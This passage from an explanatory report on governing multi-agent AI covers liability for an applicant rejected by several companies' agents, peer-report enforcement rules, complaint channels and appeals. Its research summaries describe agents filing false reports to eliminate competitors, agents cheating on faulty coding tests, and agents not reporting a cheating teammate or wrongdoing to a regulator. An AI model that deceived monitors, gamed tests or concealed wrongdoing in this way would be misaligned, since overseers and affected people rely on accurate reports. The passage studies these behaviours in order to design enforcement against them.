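An owner can escape a ban by registering a new agent, but can't as easily avoid losing money that someone else already holds. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that an agent pay a bond into escrow before it takes on a high-consequence task. If an independent AI overseer finds that the agent acted maliciously or negligently, the money goes to an insurance pool or to the harmed party. The bond outlasts the agent, and every new identity needs its own bond. The arrangement also preserves most of the owner's privacy, since the market that holds the money doesn't need to publish the owner's name. But a bond large enough to cover serious harm would exclude many honest owners.

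Insurance would spread that cost. Insurers could set premiums according to risk and refuse agents with inadequate controls, and a common pool could pay out even when nobody can establish which agent was at fault. In return, owners would probably have to show insurers their logs and test results. Tomašev and colleagues propose both schemes for future markets and say many of their measures are not yet fully developed in practice. Either scheme could help the applicant only if its rules treated her as a harmed party even though she never joined the market.

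### Who pays when every agent did its job

Suppose the applicant once took two years off to care for her father. The platform's agent ranks her slightly lower because of the gap. The vendor's agent takes a few points off her answers for lack of recent experience. The employer's agent adds the two results and rejects everyone below a cut-off, which she misses by one point. Each agent has done what its principal authorised, and neither deduction alone would have put her below the cut-off.

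Blaming the software is unlikely to work for any of the three companies. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Since January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. But as Srinivasan notes, the law doesn't settle which company must answer for the harm when three companies' systems interact.

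**Agency law** makes principals answer for what others do on their behalf. A principal is generally liable for wrongs that it authorised or later approved, and an employer for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their work. Human agents are also liable for their own wrongs, as Arbel and colleagues explain, but an AI agent can't be, although a vendor can. In July 2024, in *Mobley v Workday*, a federal court in California allowed a claim that an AI screening vendor had acted as the employer's agent. This was an early ruling, not a finding of discrimination, but it suggests that the applicant may be able to bring a claim against a vendor she never dealt with. Agency law works less well when one AI agent selects another company's while carrying out a task. Srinivasan argues that the chain of authorisation then breaks, since no person chose the combination. The applicant probably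 avoids this problem, because the employer itself chose the platform and the vendor.

**Negligence** requires a failure to take reasonable care against a foreseeable harm. A company can't easily excuse itself by saying its agent was unpredictable. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that only the kind of harm has to be foreseeable, not exactly how it happens, and that published incidents have put deployers on notice. An employer that tested each agent separately but never together might therefore be careless. The applicant would still have to prove what the combined system did, and courts are often reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely financial loss. It is less clear how much care model developers owe. California's suit against the OpenAI Foundation, filed on 16 November 2026, is testing whether a developer's safeguards were adequate. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who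 Answers?*, considers the gaps in liability especially serious for developers.

Under **product liability**, a claimant usually does not have to prove carelessness, only that a product was defective and that the defect caused her damage. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which expressly includes software, applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Courts will judge a defect partly by the product's reasonably foreseeable use and its ability to go on learning after sale, which should make it harder for a manufacturer to avoid liability for what its system learned later. But the directive compensates only for death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. Under its recitals, discrimination and purely economic loss do not by themselves create liability. The directive could therefore greatly help someone injured by a household robot but could do almost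 nothing for the applicant. American law has a further difficulty when agents come from several companies, because its component parts doctrine assumes that somebody assembled a product from fixed parts, whereas a coordinating agent may choose the parts during the task.

**Joint liability** is the closest fit for harm with several contributors. Its strongest form, joint and several liability, lets the claimant recover the whole sum from any one wrongdoer, who must then pursue the others for their shares. This greatly helps a claimant who can identify only one of them, but she must still show that this one contributed to the harm, which may be nearly impossible without records of the handoffs. Srinivasan suggests that legislators choose between joint and several liability, shares in proportion to fault, and a presumption that the developer of the coordinating agent bears primary responsibility.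 In a case like the applicant's, placing the presumption on the deployer would make more sense, because the employer set the cut-off and can reopen her application.

| Who | The applicant's best argument | Main obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Employer, which is both deployer and user | It owed her a review, and its own agent sent the rejection with its authority | Compensation for the lost job is harder to obtain than the review |
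| Recruitment platform | It contributed to a result that counted the same gap twice | Its deduction would not have cost her the job alone |
| Assessment vendor | It screened her as the employer's agent | She may not know that it exists |
| Developer of the underlying model | The model was defective or carelessly designed | Other companies decided how to use it, and her loss is mainly economic |

The applicant can claim her review without resolving any of this. The rule names the employer as the party it binds, so the employer owes her the review whichever agent caused the rejection. Liability law has to reconstruct causes after the event, while a well-written right specifies in advance who must act. This is a strong reason for rights to name a duty-bearer wherever several companies' agents share a decision. Disputes about causation then affect only compensation and how the companies divide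 the bill.

Strict liability, which doesn't depend on fault, would also simplify compensation. *Law at the Speed of AI* leaves open whether deployers should be strictly liable, but warns that this could deter organisations from using agents at all if they have no practical way to manage and insure the risk.

### Whether the group itself could be responsible

The philosopher Christian List has argued that some groups are agents in their own right. He told Franklin and Rachman (2026), in *Q&A*, that a group qualifies if it represents its environment, has goals and can act on its environment to pursue them. A suitably organised company meets these conditions, unlike a crowd crossing a square. Treating a company as an agent matters when it causes harm and no employee, manager or director is individually to blame. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, and corporate liability fills it by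 making the company pay. List thinks that AI systems may produce similar gaps, and that without some way of closing them, nobody could be held liable for a harm, as with an avalanche.

Tomašev and colleagues draw on the same idea in proposing legal structures modelled on the firm for groups of AI agents. List is more cautious about what would follow. A court can take a company's assets, but List leaves open what the equivalent would be for a group of AI systems.

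Arbel and colleagues would give the group assets to lose. Their "A-corp" is a corporation that humans own and AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts and face lawsuits in its own name, and its acts would have legal effect only with a secure digital certificate. This would provide thin identity, since the certificate would link every act to the human owners. Thick identity is supposed to emerge by itself. Whatever their goals, the AI systems in charge need money and computing power to pursue them, so they should be careful about whom they trust with the certificate. An A-corp that chooses badly will lose its resources and fail. The survivors should act coherently enough for the threat of damages to influence them.

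Their case for penalising AI systems directly is better than it may first appear. They ask what would happen if the law could punish only Walmart when one of its employees committed murder. The employee knows the plan and can easily stop, while the company may have had no warning. Similarly, even careful owners can't watch every decision their agents make, and some owners are abroad, dead or bankrupt. The argument works only if AI systems have stable enough goals to respond to a loss of resources. Another problem is that careless A-corps disappear by running out of money, and then they can't compensate the people they harmed.

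Hadfield and colleagues warn that legal personhood could let people evade liability by shifting it onto an agent, adding to existing worries about corporate liability shields. An owner could put its riskiest work in an A-corp with few assets and keep the profits elsewhere. Arbel and colleagues would still hold owners responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented, but a claimant would have to prove that. Hadfield and colleagues also doubt that personhood is necessary, since contract, property and tort law already apply to the people and companies behind agents. Argentina's Congress is nonetheless considering a bill from President Javier Milei that would recognise AI-run companies, and a proposal for an "Artificial Intelligence Company" appeared in Delaware in July 2026.

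The three agents that dealt with the applicant would probably fail List's test. They exchanged a rank and a score on behalf of companies with different aims, which is closer to a supply chain than to a firm. Treating them as a group wouldn't help her anyway, because the group would have no money and no staff to review her application, while the three companies have both. Group liability would be more useful where nobody can find the owners, but a court is also least likely to find any assets in those cases, unless the law required a bond or insurance before the agents began to operate.

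## Detecting violations through reports from other agents

Tracing an act to its principal helps only after someone notices that the act broke a rule. A company that runs all the agents can watch them all, but when agents have different owners, each owner sees only part of what happened. Peer reports, in which one agent accuses another of breaking a rule, could supply some of the missing information.

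### Why nobody sees everything

Reid and colleagues describe a marketplace where sellers' agents watch one another's prices. Each agent learns that competitors match a price cut but often follow a price rise, and prices settle well above the competitive level even though the sellers exchange no messages. A seller won't find an agreement in its own agent's logs. The marketplace can detect the pattern because every price passes through it, but on the open internet there is no platform between the agents.

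A central monitor would need records from every owner. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) lists what platforms should log to detect collusion, including messages between agents, actions such as bids and prices, and whatever agents read from or write to memory. Much of this is commercially sensitive. Owners also have a reason to withhold the most damaging records, and even a monitor with complete records can miss collusion.

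Reports from other agents reduce the monitoring a platform has to do. An agent that deals with another already sees some of its conduct, and the platform has to examine only the agents that are reported. But the reporting agent may be lying. *MPAC* (2026), which proposes a protocol for coordinating agents with different principals, warns that such agents may have incentives to misreport what happened.

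### Reporting rivals to get rid of them

Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, tested how well peer reports work when some of the agents are misaligned, meaning that they don't behave as their developers or the platform intended. They simulated three settings:

- In **social media marketing**, each agent promotes a product, and 64 simulated users vote for their favourite posts. The rules, adapted from Meta's advertising policies, prohibit deceptive claims and discriminatory advertising, among other things.
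- In the **chatbot competition**, two agents answer the same request and five simulated users choose the better answer. The rules come from OpenAI's policies.
- In the **fishery**, up to 20 agents share a lake that starts with 3,000 fish. Each can take up to 100 fish a round, and the fishery collapses for everyone if the stock falls below 100. The rules come from a United Nations code on responsible fishing.

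Each simulation ran for up to 15 rounds, and half of its agents were misaligned. Ye and Steinhardt ran each configuration 8 times with different random seeds. Any agent could report any other, and an agent that the platform removed earned nothing afterward.

They produced misaligned agents in two ways. To represent models that go wrong by accident, they trained a model on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the three settings. To represent deliberate misuse, they gave agents one of three prompts, listed here from mildest to most explicit: an instruction to win at all costs, a hint that the agent could use the enforcement system to eliminate competitors, and an instruction to invent reasons for reporting competitors.

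The first enforcement rule removed any agent that another agent reported. In the marketing and chatbot settings, the agents trained on bad advice and insecure code filed a much larger share of false reports than the well-behaved agents did, although nobody had trained or told them to. One of them reasoned that it would report an agent with a competing product because "it's always good to eliminate competition". The rule removed well-behaved agents almost as fast as misaligned ones. A second model family behaved similarly, and increasing the training data from 10,000 to 20,000 examples led to more false reports.

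In the fishery, the same kind of agent mostly reported accurately. Ye and Steinhardt attribute this to the agents' incentives. A marketing agent benefits from removing any competitor, whether or not it lies to customers. But overfishing reduces everyone's future catch, so even a selfish agent has a reason to report the real offenders.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because removing a careful fisher would also leave more fish for the others. Agents with the "win at all costs" prompt filed many false reports in the fishery, and most of the agents were gone within three rounds. Still, the comparison suggests that, as a rule of thumb, a peer report deserves more trust when the alleged violation harms the reporter and less when the reporter would gain from the accused agent's removal whether or not the accusation is true.

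### Five ways to handle a report

Ye and Steinhardt compared five rules, each of which tries to fix a problem with an earlier one.

**Remove on report**, the rule described above, requires almost nothing of the platform, but a reporter can remove a competitor with a single lie.

Before acting on a report, the platform has a small language model read the rules, the reporter's reason and the accused agent's actions over the last three rounds. The model scores the report 1 for a clear violation, 0.5 if it is uncertain and 0 for no violation, and the platform removes the accused only on a score of 1. This filters out many invented accusations. But the platform has to run the model on every report, and an agent whose false report fails can file another in the next round without penalty.

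Under a rule that Ye and Steinhardt call **Backfire**, the platform removes the reporter if the check doesn't confirm the violation. This deters agents from flooding the platform with false reports. But it also removes honest agents that make one mistake or whose correct report the small model wrongly rejects.

**Weight reports by reputation.** The platform keeps a score for each agent's reliability as a reporter:

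reputation = (α + v) / (α + β + v + f)

Here v is the number of the agent's reports that the checker confirmed and f is the number it rejected. Ye and Steinhardt set α to 2 and β to 1, so a newcomer starts with a reputation of 2/3, as if it had already filed two valid reports and one false one.

When an agent files a report, the platform adds the reporter's reputation to a suspicion score for the accused. It runs a check only once that score reaches 2/3, and then updates the reputation of every agent that contributed. One report from a newcomer is enough to start a check, but one from an agent known for false reports isn't. A false report makes the reporter's later accusations count for less but doesn't get the reporter removed.

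The weakness of this rule is that agents can protect their reputations by mixing true reports with false ones. If a third of an agent's reports are false, its reputation settles at 2/3, the same as a newcomer's. If half the agents in the population are misaligned, it shouldn't be hard to find real violations to report.

**Make each false report cost more than the last.** The fifth rule replaces f in the formula with a penalty that grows:

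reputation = (α + v) / (α + β + v + k × (1 + 2 + … + f))

Ye and Steinhardt set the penalty factor k to 3, so the first false report counts as 3, the second as 6 and the third as 9. Suppose an agent has filed three valid reports and three false ones. Under the symmetric rule, its reputation is (2 + 3) / (3 + 3 + 3), or about 0.56. Under the escalating rule, the false reports add 18 to the denominator instead of 3, and its reputation is 5/24, or about 0.21. Starting a check would take two reports at a reputation of 0.56, or four at 0.21.

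They also analysed an intermediate version in which every false report counts as 3. The table compares the three versions, and its last column gives the maximum number of false reports an agent could make in 300 reports without its reputation ever falling below a newcomer's.

| Version | Penalty for f false reports | Reputation after 3 valid and 3 false | Most false reports in 300 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
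| Symmetric | f | 0.56 | 100 |
| Fixed, k = 3 | 3f | 0.33 | 42 |
| Escalating, k = 3 | 3 × (1 + 2 + … + f) | 0.21 | 9 |

The escalating rule is very effective against laundering, but it would eventually silence honest reporters too. Ye and Steinhardt prove that an agent's reputation tends to zero if any constant share of its reports is false, however small. An agent that is wrong 5% of the time would have a reputation of about 0.54 after 200 reports and 0.20 after 1,000, and some of those errors might be the checker's rather than the agent's. Simulations of 15 rounds are too short to show this problem. A permanent marketplace would probably need to let old mistakes expire, but this would also help liars who are willing to wait.

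A liar could also register again as a newcomer and start at 2/3, unless the platform linked each new identity to its owner. *Internet 3.0* (2025), a proposal for ranking agents, instead gives newcomers' reports little weight at first. That weight grows gradually, or faster if the agent has stronger verification or has put up a stake. This is safer against fake identities but worse for someone who is wronged once and has never filed a report before.

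Fake identities are a serious concern in practice. Reid and colleagues cite security researchers who traced the more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for agents, to only about 17,000 people. They add that language models tend to overweight praise when they combine opinions about an agent. They conclude that no reputation system in use both resists fake identities and corrects for this bias. An experiment in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) is more encouraging, although it involved only two colluding agents, which are far easier to outvote than a thousand fake accounts. The two praised each other and falsely criticized everyone else, but most of the models tested compared the reports, discounted the false ones and stopped cooperating with the pair.

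### Catching violators without removing the innocent

A platform could catch every violator by removing everyone, so a fair comparison must also count the innocent agents removed. Ye and Steinhardt tracked the share of violators and the share of innocent agents that each rule had removed after each round. They combined the two shares into a score, where 1 means the rule did no better than removing agents at random and higher scores are better. Three settings and four kinds of misaligned agent gave 12 combinations to test.

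| Rule | Best in | First or second in | Lowest score | Highest score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remove on report | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0.74 | 3.14 |
| Check first | 2 | 3 | 0.92 | 5.07 |
| Punish rejected reporters | 5 | 6 | 0.72 | 6.83 |
| Reputation weighting | 1 | 4 | 1.25 | 7.65 |
| Escalating reputation loss | 4 | 11 | 1.77 | 4.47 |

The escalating rule was the most consistent, but it won outright in only four combinations. Punishing rejected reporters won in five, all where a prompt had hinted at or demanded abuse of the reporting system. Such agents file so many false reports that they can be identified from the reports alone. But punishing rejected reporters also had the worst score of all, below random removal, in the chatbot setting with accidentally misaligned agents. It punishes honest mistakes too, and in one marketing test it removed about twice the share of innocent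 agents that the escalating rule did while catching about as many violators.

A platform that doesn't know what kind of misaligned agents it will face should probably choose the escalating rule, as Ye and Steinhardt recommend. In 8 of the 12 combinations, the rule also used fewer resources than checking every report, because reports from agents with poor reputations often didn't trigger a check.

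The exact ranking is less certain. In the marketing setting with accidentally misaligned agents, the escalating rule scored 2.76 over eight seeds, but 3.40 in a separate test of the same configuration with four seeds. That difference is larger than many of the gaps between rules. A cautious rule can also score very well while leaving most violators active. For example, it could catch only three in ten violators and still get a very good score if it removed almost no other agents.

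The right amount of caution depends on how much harm removal would do. Wrongly removing one of a large company's hundred marketing agents is a nuisance, but wrongly removing a sole trader's only agent could mean losing the business. The simulations treated both mistakes as equal and did not include appeals, which might have restored some wrongly removed agents.

Three simplifications limit how far the results apply to real platforms. First, Ye and Steinhardt set agents up as either good or bad, while many real agents would follow most rules and bend a few. Second, they counted an agent as a violator after even one violation in 15 rounds. Third, removal was the only penalty. A warning or a temporary suspension would do less damage when the checker was wrong, and might change which enforcement rule performed best.

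The third simplification is that an AI judge decided which agents had really broken the rules. A more expensive AI judge agreed with it about 81–89% of agents, and most of the disagreements were violations that the first judge had missed, so some of the "innocent" agents that the rules removed were probably guilty. The judge could also read agents' private reasoning, while the platform's checker, like a real platform, saw only their actions. An agent that planned to deceive customers but wrote a harmless-looking post could count as a violator without giving the platform any evidence.

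All this evidence concerns norms. The rules against deceptive advertising protect customers, but the simulated customers could only vote for posts, not report them.

### Whether agents report at all

A good rule for weighing reports achieves little if few agents file them. Ye and Steinhardt's prompts told agents that reporting violations was every agent's responsibility, but agents in early chatbot trials rarely considered reporting an opponent whose answer was clearly harmful, so Ye and Steinhardt had to add a reminder.

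In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) measured this more directly. They gave agents coding tasks with one faulty test that no honest solution could pass. In some teams, a scripted teammate announced in the group chat that it had cheated to pass its own faulty test. The other agents mentioned this in their final reports to the user in 31.0% of cases when told that a human auditor would review the chat, and in 29.0% when not told, which is not a statistically significant difference.

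Reporting depended far more on the model than on the auditor. Two Claude models reported the teammate in about 87–97% of cases, while the other five models did so in 0–20%. One of the five, GPT-5.6 Sol, never opened the message. The two Claude models were also the only ones that never cheated, so the models that rarely reported cheating were the same ones that cheated. Detection in a marketplace could therefore be excellent or almost absent depending on which models its members use, and the people running it might not know which is the case.

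Training can also change how willing an agent is to report. *Avalon-M1* (2026) followed agents through training in which they earned rewards collectively. In one scenario, at every stage of training, at least 99% of the agents playing engineers refused to sign a doctored safety report. But the share who also told the regulator fell from 68% to below 40% before recovering to 68%. In another scenario, reporting declined and didn't recover. An agent that refuses to take part in wrongdoing may still not tell anyone about it, and developers who test only for refusal would miss this.

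On Moltbook, agents criticise one another without any formal reporting system. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) found that they were more likely to caution or challenge a post's author when the post contained instructions that others might act on. When automated posts flooded the site in February 2026, members complained in 21 of the 30 affected communities that discussed the flood, according to *MoltNet* (2026). But the criticism seems to have little effect on its targets. *Do Agents Repair When Challenged -- or Just Reply?* (2026) found that challenged authors returned to the discussion in only 1.2% of cases. These complaints could still be useful evidence if a platform collected and checked them.

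Ye and Steinhardt suggest that a platform could get more reports by requiring each agent to review a randomly chosen agent every few rounds, or by paying a small bonus for accurate reports. Compulsory review seems better where the main problem is that agents don't report, because the reporter doesn't choose its target and can't easily single out a competitor. It would also produce reports about agents that nobody has a selfish reason to accuse.

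### Complaints from people outside the system

The job applicant can't file a peer report, because she has no agent on the recruitment platform. The agents that could report on her behalf belong to the employer, the platform and the vendor. These companies do business together and lose nothing when she doesn't get her review, so unlike the fishers, they have no selfish reason to report accurately, or at all.

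People's complaints already reveal many problems that software misses. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites an analysis of failures in generative AI cloud services in which humans reported 38.3% of the incidents and automated monitors caught the rest. The paper argues that some diffuse harms come to light only if the people affected report them. Public databases such as the AI Incident Database accept reports from anyone, but they exist to record and study incidents, and an entry wouldn't get the applicant her review.

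To help a job applicant, a complaint channel would need several features that peer reporting lacks. The notice that software made the decision would also have to list where she can complain. She should be able to complain without naming the company at fault. The employer could make this possible by giving her a reference number when she applies, which the body handling complaints could use to find every company that processed her application.

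The reference number would also offer some protection against fake complaints. Reputation is a poor filter for people who may complain only once, but a channel could limit complaints to one per real application. A competitor that wanted to file many false complaints against the vendor would then have to submit an application for each one. A determined attacker could still do this with software that writes applications, but the attack would be slower and easier to notice.

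The channel would also have to treat failed complaints differently. If the applicant suspects that the vendor marks down people who have cared for relatives, a checker that reads only her file will probably find a slightly low score and no violation. Under the rule that punishes rejected reporters, she would lose access to the channel because she couldn't prove something that only the vendor's records could show. Under the escalating rule, her next complaint would count for much less. The channel should therefore penalize outsiders only for complaints they knew were false.

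Her complaint could be useful even if it didn't prove a violation. If forty applicants to different employers reported the same suspicion, and their reference numbers all led to one vendor, a regulator would have good grounds to demand that vendor's scores for everyone with a similar career gap. No single employer could see that pattern, nor could the applicants by themselves. The body that receives complaints would have to keep the rejected ones and compare them across companies.

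## Deciding disputed claims and hearing appeals

A complaint only opens a case. Suppose the employer replies that a recruiter did review the applicant's file. Somebody then has to decide whether that is true, whether the review was good enough, and what the employer must do if it wasn't.

Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that people subject to AI decisions need a credible second look, meaning an accessible way to challenge a decision, impartial review and effective redress. For the applicant, this means notice of the decision, reasons for it, evidence, an independent decider, an appeal and a remedy. A single company that ran every agent could at least supply the notice, reasons and evidence itself, but when three companies are involved, even those can be missing.

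### From rejection to remedy

The applicant can lose her claim at the start by not knowing she has one. *Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) describes a week-long marketplace in which Anthropic's Claude agents bought and sold goods for 69 employees. In some runs, each person was randomly assigned a stronger or a weaker model. People with the weaker model got worse prices but rated the fairness of their deals almost the same as the others did, because they couldn't see the deals they might have had. An applicant who sees only a polite rejection is in the same position. The employer therefore has to have the duty to give notice, because the applicant can't ask about something she doesn't suspect.

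Decisions are harder to explain when several agents share them. Suppose a job applicant is rejected because the employer's agent counted her career gap twice. The platform and the vendor can each truthfully explain their own small deduction for the gap, but neither explanation accounts for the rejection. The employer must therefore have a duty to explain the whole result to her.

The evidence is also scattered, so a decider needs the power to demand records from all three companies, including the vendor the applicant has never heard of. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, propose that each action have an identifier and that different people see different views of the same record. An auditor would see permissions and policy versions. The applicant would see only the action that involved her, the authority claimed for it, the organisation responsible and how to get the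 action corrected. This would protect other applicants' data, but the companies would have to keep the records long enough for her to discover the problem and complain. If the employer can't produce any record of the review, the decider should probably presume that it never took place, because otherwise an employer would be better off keeping no records.

An appeal adds little if the second decider relies on the same summary as the first. Suppose the employer's agent wrote that the recruiter "considered all relevant experience", and both deciders relied on that statement. The applicant has then had two hearings without anyone checking whether the recruiter opened the vendor's file.

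A successful claim can still come too late, because an order to reopen her application is worth little once somebody else has the job. A decider could pause the hiring while it considers a strong claim, although this would be unfair to the other candidates if it took months. After the post is filled, she may have to settle for a genuine review, a corrected score and possibly compensation, which raises the question of which company pays. Any other employer that received the vendor's score should also get the correction. Abiri wants remedies to fix the rule as well as the individual outcome, which here would mean the employer stops counting career gaps twice.

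In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) studied 43 real disputes in which people made such demands over AI systems, and found six kinds of resistance. Organisations denied responsibility, denied or downplayed the harm, restricted people's ability to challenge them, defended the algorithm, avoided scrutiny, or delayed and made strategic concessions. Denying responsibility is especially easy in the applicant's case, since each company can blame the other two. Successes were often partial or reversible, and Pi and colleagues advise treating implementation as a separate stage that needs continued pressure. They selected well-documented, high-impact disputes, so their cases can't show how often an ordinary claim fails. But the demands came from real people and groups, many of whom had suffered the harm themselves, so the cases are better evidence about rights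 than most experiments with agents.

They also recommend framing a challenge around procedural rights and not solely as a technical dispute. This helps the applicant, who would need the vendor's data to prove that its model is biased against carers. If she claims instead that nobody reviewed her application, the employer has to answer from its own records.

### What designers of agent systems describe

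Shi and DiFranzo looked for these procedures in 63 public documents about AI agents: 46 research papers and 17 other sources, such as technical documentation and governance frameworks. For each function, they recorded whether a reader could find a clear description of it.

| Function | Clear | Partial | Unclear | Absent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tools through which the agent acts | 40 | 15 | 8 | 0 |
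| Monitoring or records of its actions | 37 | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| A checkpoint before a consequential action | 6 | 40 | 12 | 4 |
| An independent check of the result | 4 | 36 | 20 | 2 |
| Recovery from a harmful action | 2 | 38 | 20 | 2 |
| A way for people to contest an action | 1 | 28 | 31 | 3 |

(The rows for checkpoints, independent checks and recovery each add up to 62, because Shi and DiFranzo judged that the function did not apply to one document.)

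They defined recovery as a way to undo, pause, compensate for or otherwise repair an effect outside the system. Retrying the same task did not count, because a second attempt doesn't help someone whose booking an agent has already cancelled. The only clear description of how to contest an action came from general work on contestable AI, not from an account of a running agent system.

These counts describe public documents, and companies may have appeal procedures that they don't publish. Shi and DiFranzo chose documents with plenty of technical detail, and one person did the main coding without a completed independent check. Research papers also have little reason to discuss complaints. But the 17 other sources were no better, since none clearly described recovery and only one clearly described contestation. The review is evidence about whether designers describe the procedures a rights holder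 would need, but it doesn't show whether anyone's right was upheld.

People who didn't delegate the task to the agent fare worst. A customer whose own agent books the wrong flight has an account, a history of instructions and somebody to contact. Another passenger on the same booking may have none of these, and may learn of the mistake only at the airport. Thirty of the documents clearly acknowledged effects on third parties, but they rarely gave those people notice or a way to complain. The applicant is one of these third parties, because the employer delegated the work and she bears the result.

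### Choosing a decider

A **platform** can usually decide a claim fastest. It already holds many of the records and can reverse an action directly, so it is a sensible place to take a complaint about a late delivery or a duplicate order first. It is a poor judge of the applicant's case because its ranking contributed to her rejection and employers are its customers. An outside appeal body helps with part of this problem. Abiri discusses Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions and publishes reasoned opinions. Such bodies can make decisions less arbitrary, but they don't justify a private company's power to make them.

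An **AI adjudicator** could give every claimant a hearing at very low cost, including the many whose claims are too small for a court. The American Arbitration Association introduced one in November 2025 for construction disputes argued on documents alone. A human arbitrator reviews each decision before it becomes an award. Unlike the applicant, the parties to these disputes are businesses that agreed to arbitrate and can assemble their own documents.

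Her complaint might also be less persuasive to an AI adjudicator. Baronchelli cites experiments by Laurito and colleagues in which language models choosing between comparable goods tended to favour those described by language models, and did so more than human evaluators. If the employer's AI drafts its reply and she writes her complaint herself, an AI adjudicator could favour the employer for reasons unrelated to the facts. Nobody has shown this effect in arbitration, but anyone introducing an AI adjudicator could easily test for it by having a model rewrite one side's statement and checking whether the ruling changes.

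A **human tribunal** is slower and more expensive, but if the law gives it the power, it can question the recruiter, order the vendor to produce its file and bind companies that never agreed to its rules. Human judgment alone isn't enough. Shi and DiFranzo point out that a reviewer who receives only a summary from the system under review may inherit that system's blind spots.

The best arrangement is probably a cheap first decision by a platform or an AI system, with a right to appeal to a human tribunal. The applicant should be able to go straight to the tribunal when the platform is a party to the dispute. The first stage would reduce the tribunal's caseload, though somebody would still have to fund the tribunal.

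Törnberg's principle of accountable and contestable authority is one way to judge any of these deciders. Explicit rules should establish who may decide, the decider should record its decisions and reasons, and an independent body should be able to overturn those decisions. He would also make authority depend on demonstrated performance, so that no agent or operator holds it permanently. He recognises the risk that performance measures encourage conformity. For example, an adjudicator that kept its position by avoiding reversals would learn to predict the appeal body's decisions, including the mistaken ones.

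His other principles cover contributions to shared work, separation of conflicting functions, independent judgment, error correction, human control over purposes, and revision of the rules in light of experience. Separating functions matters most for the applicant, because it would stop the platform from both ranking her and ruling on the ranking. Törnberg has built several of the principles into MoltJournal, a scientific journal for AI research agents with machine-readable rules and a public log of decisions. He presents the journal as an illustration, so it doesn't yet show that the principles work.

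### Several models may amount to one judge

A panel of different models looks like an inexpensive way to make AI adjudication safer, but it works only if the models make different mistakes.

Suppose each AI judge is wrong in 10% of cases and the majority decides. If the errors are independent, a panel of three is wrong in 2.8% of cases and a panel of nine in about 0.1%. Now suppose that half of each judge's errors come from a flaw that all of them share. The panel of three is wrong in about 5.8% of cases and the panel of nine in 5.0%. Adding judges can never bring the rate below 5%, because every judge is wrong in the cases that trigger the shared flaw. The panel would be unanimous in those cases, so they would also look the most certain.

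Shared flaws are likely because developers train models on much of the same text, and sometimes on one another's output. Törnberg warns that agreement among such agents may provide little independent evidence. If their training data describes a career gap as a sign of weak commitment, every judge may find the vendor's deduction reasonable. The vendor's agent might also run on the same model as one of the judges.

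Törnberg suggests choosing reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different model families, and recording each reviewer's assessment before they see the others'. Recording assessments first prevents reviewers from copying an early mistake, but it doesn't correct mistakes they learned in training. Different evidence may help more than different models. If a vendor withholds a page from the file, nine reviewers who read only that file will all miss it, whereas one reviewer who obtains the page may decide correctly.

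A panel is still useful for finding difficult cases. In Ye and Steinhardt's simulations, two AI judges sometimes disagreed, and a real system could send such cases to a person. It should also send a random sample of unanimous decisions, because disagreements won't reveal errors that all the judges make. An operator could measure how independent the judges are by giving them cases with known answers and counting how often they get the same ones wrong.

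### Disputes between platforms

Better judges within each platform can't settle disputes between platforms. Baronchelli expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between them. Each platform would then be a separate sovereign, whereas the philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought the cure for disorder was a single one.

Imagine that a traveller's assistant, run by one platform, books a room through a hotel's agent on another. The traveller cancels and asks for a refund. The first platform checks its logs and finds that its agent asked for a refundable room. The second finds that its agent offered a non-refundable one and received an acceptance. Each platform concludes that its own agent followed the rules, and the traveller doesn't get the money back.

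The platforms could avoid this by agreeing in advance on a neutral arbitrator and on which record counts if their logs differ. Agreeing is much easier within a common framework than in an open setting, where two agents may meet only once. An agreement between platforms binds only the platforms, so it should let the traveller start a case without either platform's permission.

Courts are the usual fallback, but their rulings are hard to enforce against a company with no establishment or assets in their jurisdiction. Pi and colleagues cite Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that had neither in the EU and did not comply with fines under European data protection law. A ruling against a platform based abroad could also go unenforced.

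Some grievances have no obvious defendant. Baronchelli points out that people authorise their agents' individual bargains, but not the standard terms that emerge when thousands of agents deal with one another. If non-refundable bookings become normal in this way, the traveller has no decision to appeal against. A regulator that can set terms for the whole market would be more useful than an arbitrator. Baronchelli favours dividing powers among different institutions, as in existing markets.

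### The European bodies that already hear claims

If the applicant lived in the European Union, her strongest claim would probably be under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The recitals give online recruitment without human intervention as an example. If the law allowed the decision because it was necessary for a contract or because she had consented, she would still have the right to obtain human intervention, give her view and contest the result. She could also go to court or complain to a data protection authority, which can order a company to comply.

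The vendor may also have duties under Article 22. In the *SCHUFA* case of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A candidate score that an employer relies on heavily looks similar. But Article 22 does not apply if a person really weighs the file and makes the decision, so a dispute may depend on how much the recruiter did. The rules may also change, because the European Commission's November 2025 package also covers the GDPR (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*).

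The EU's AI Act adds further routes for disputes and appeals. It classes recruitment systems that filter or evaluate candidates as high-risk, but a 2026 amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, postponed most of the rules for these systems.

| Article of the AI Act | What it offers the applicant | Applies from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 26(11) | Notice that a high-risk system is involved in a decision about her | 2 December 2027 |
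| 77 | An equality body or similar authority can obtain documents about the system | 2 August 2026 |
| 85 | A complaint to a market surveillance authority | 2 August 2026 |
| 86 | An explanation from the employer | 2 August 2026, but see below |

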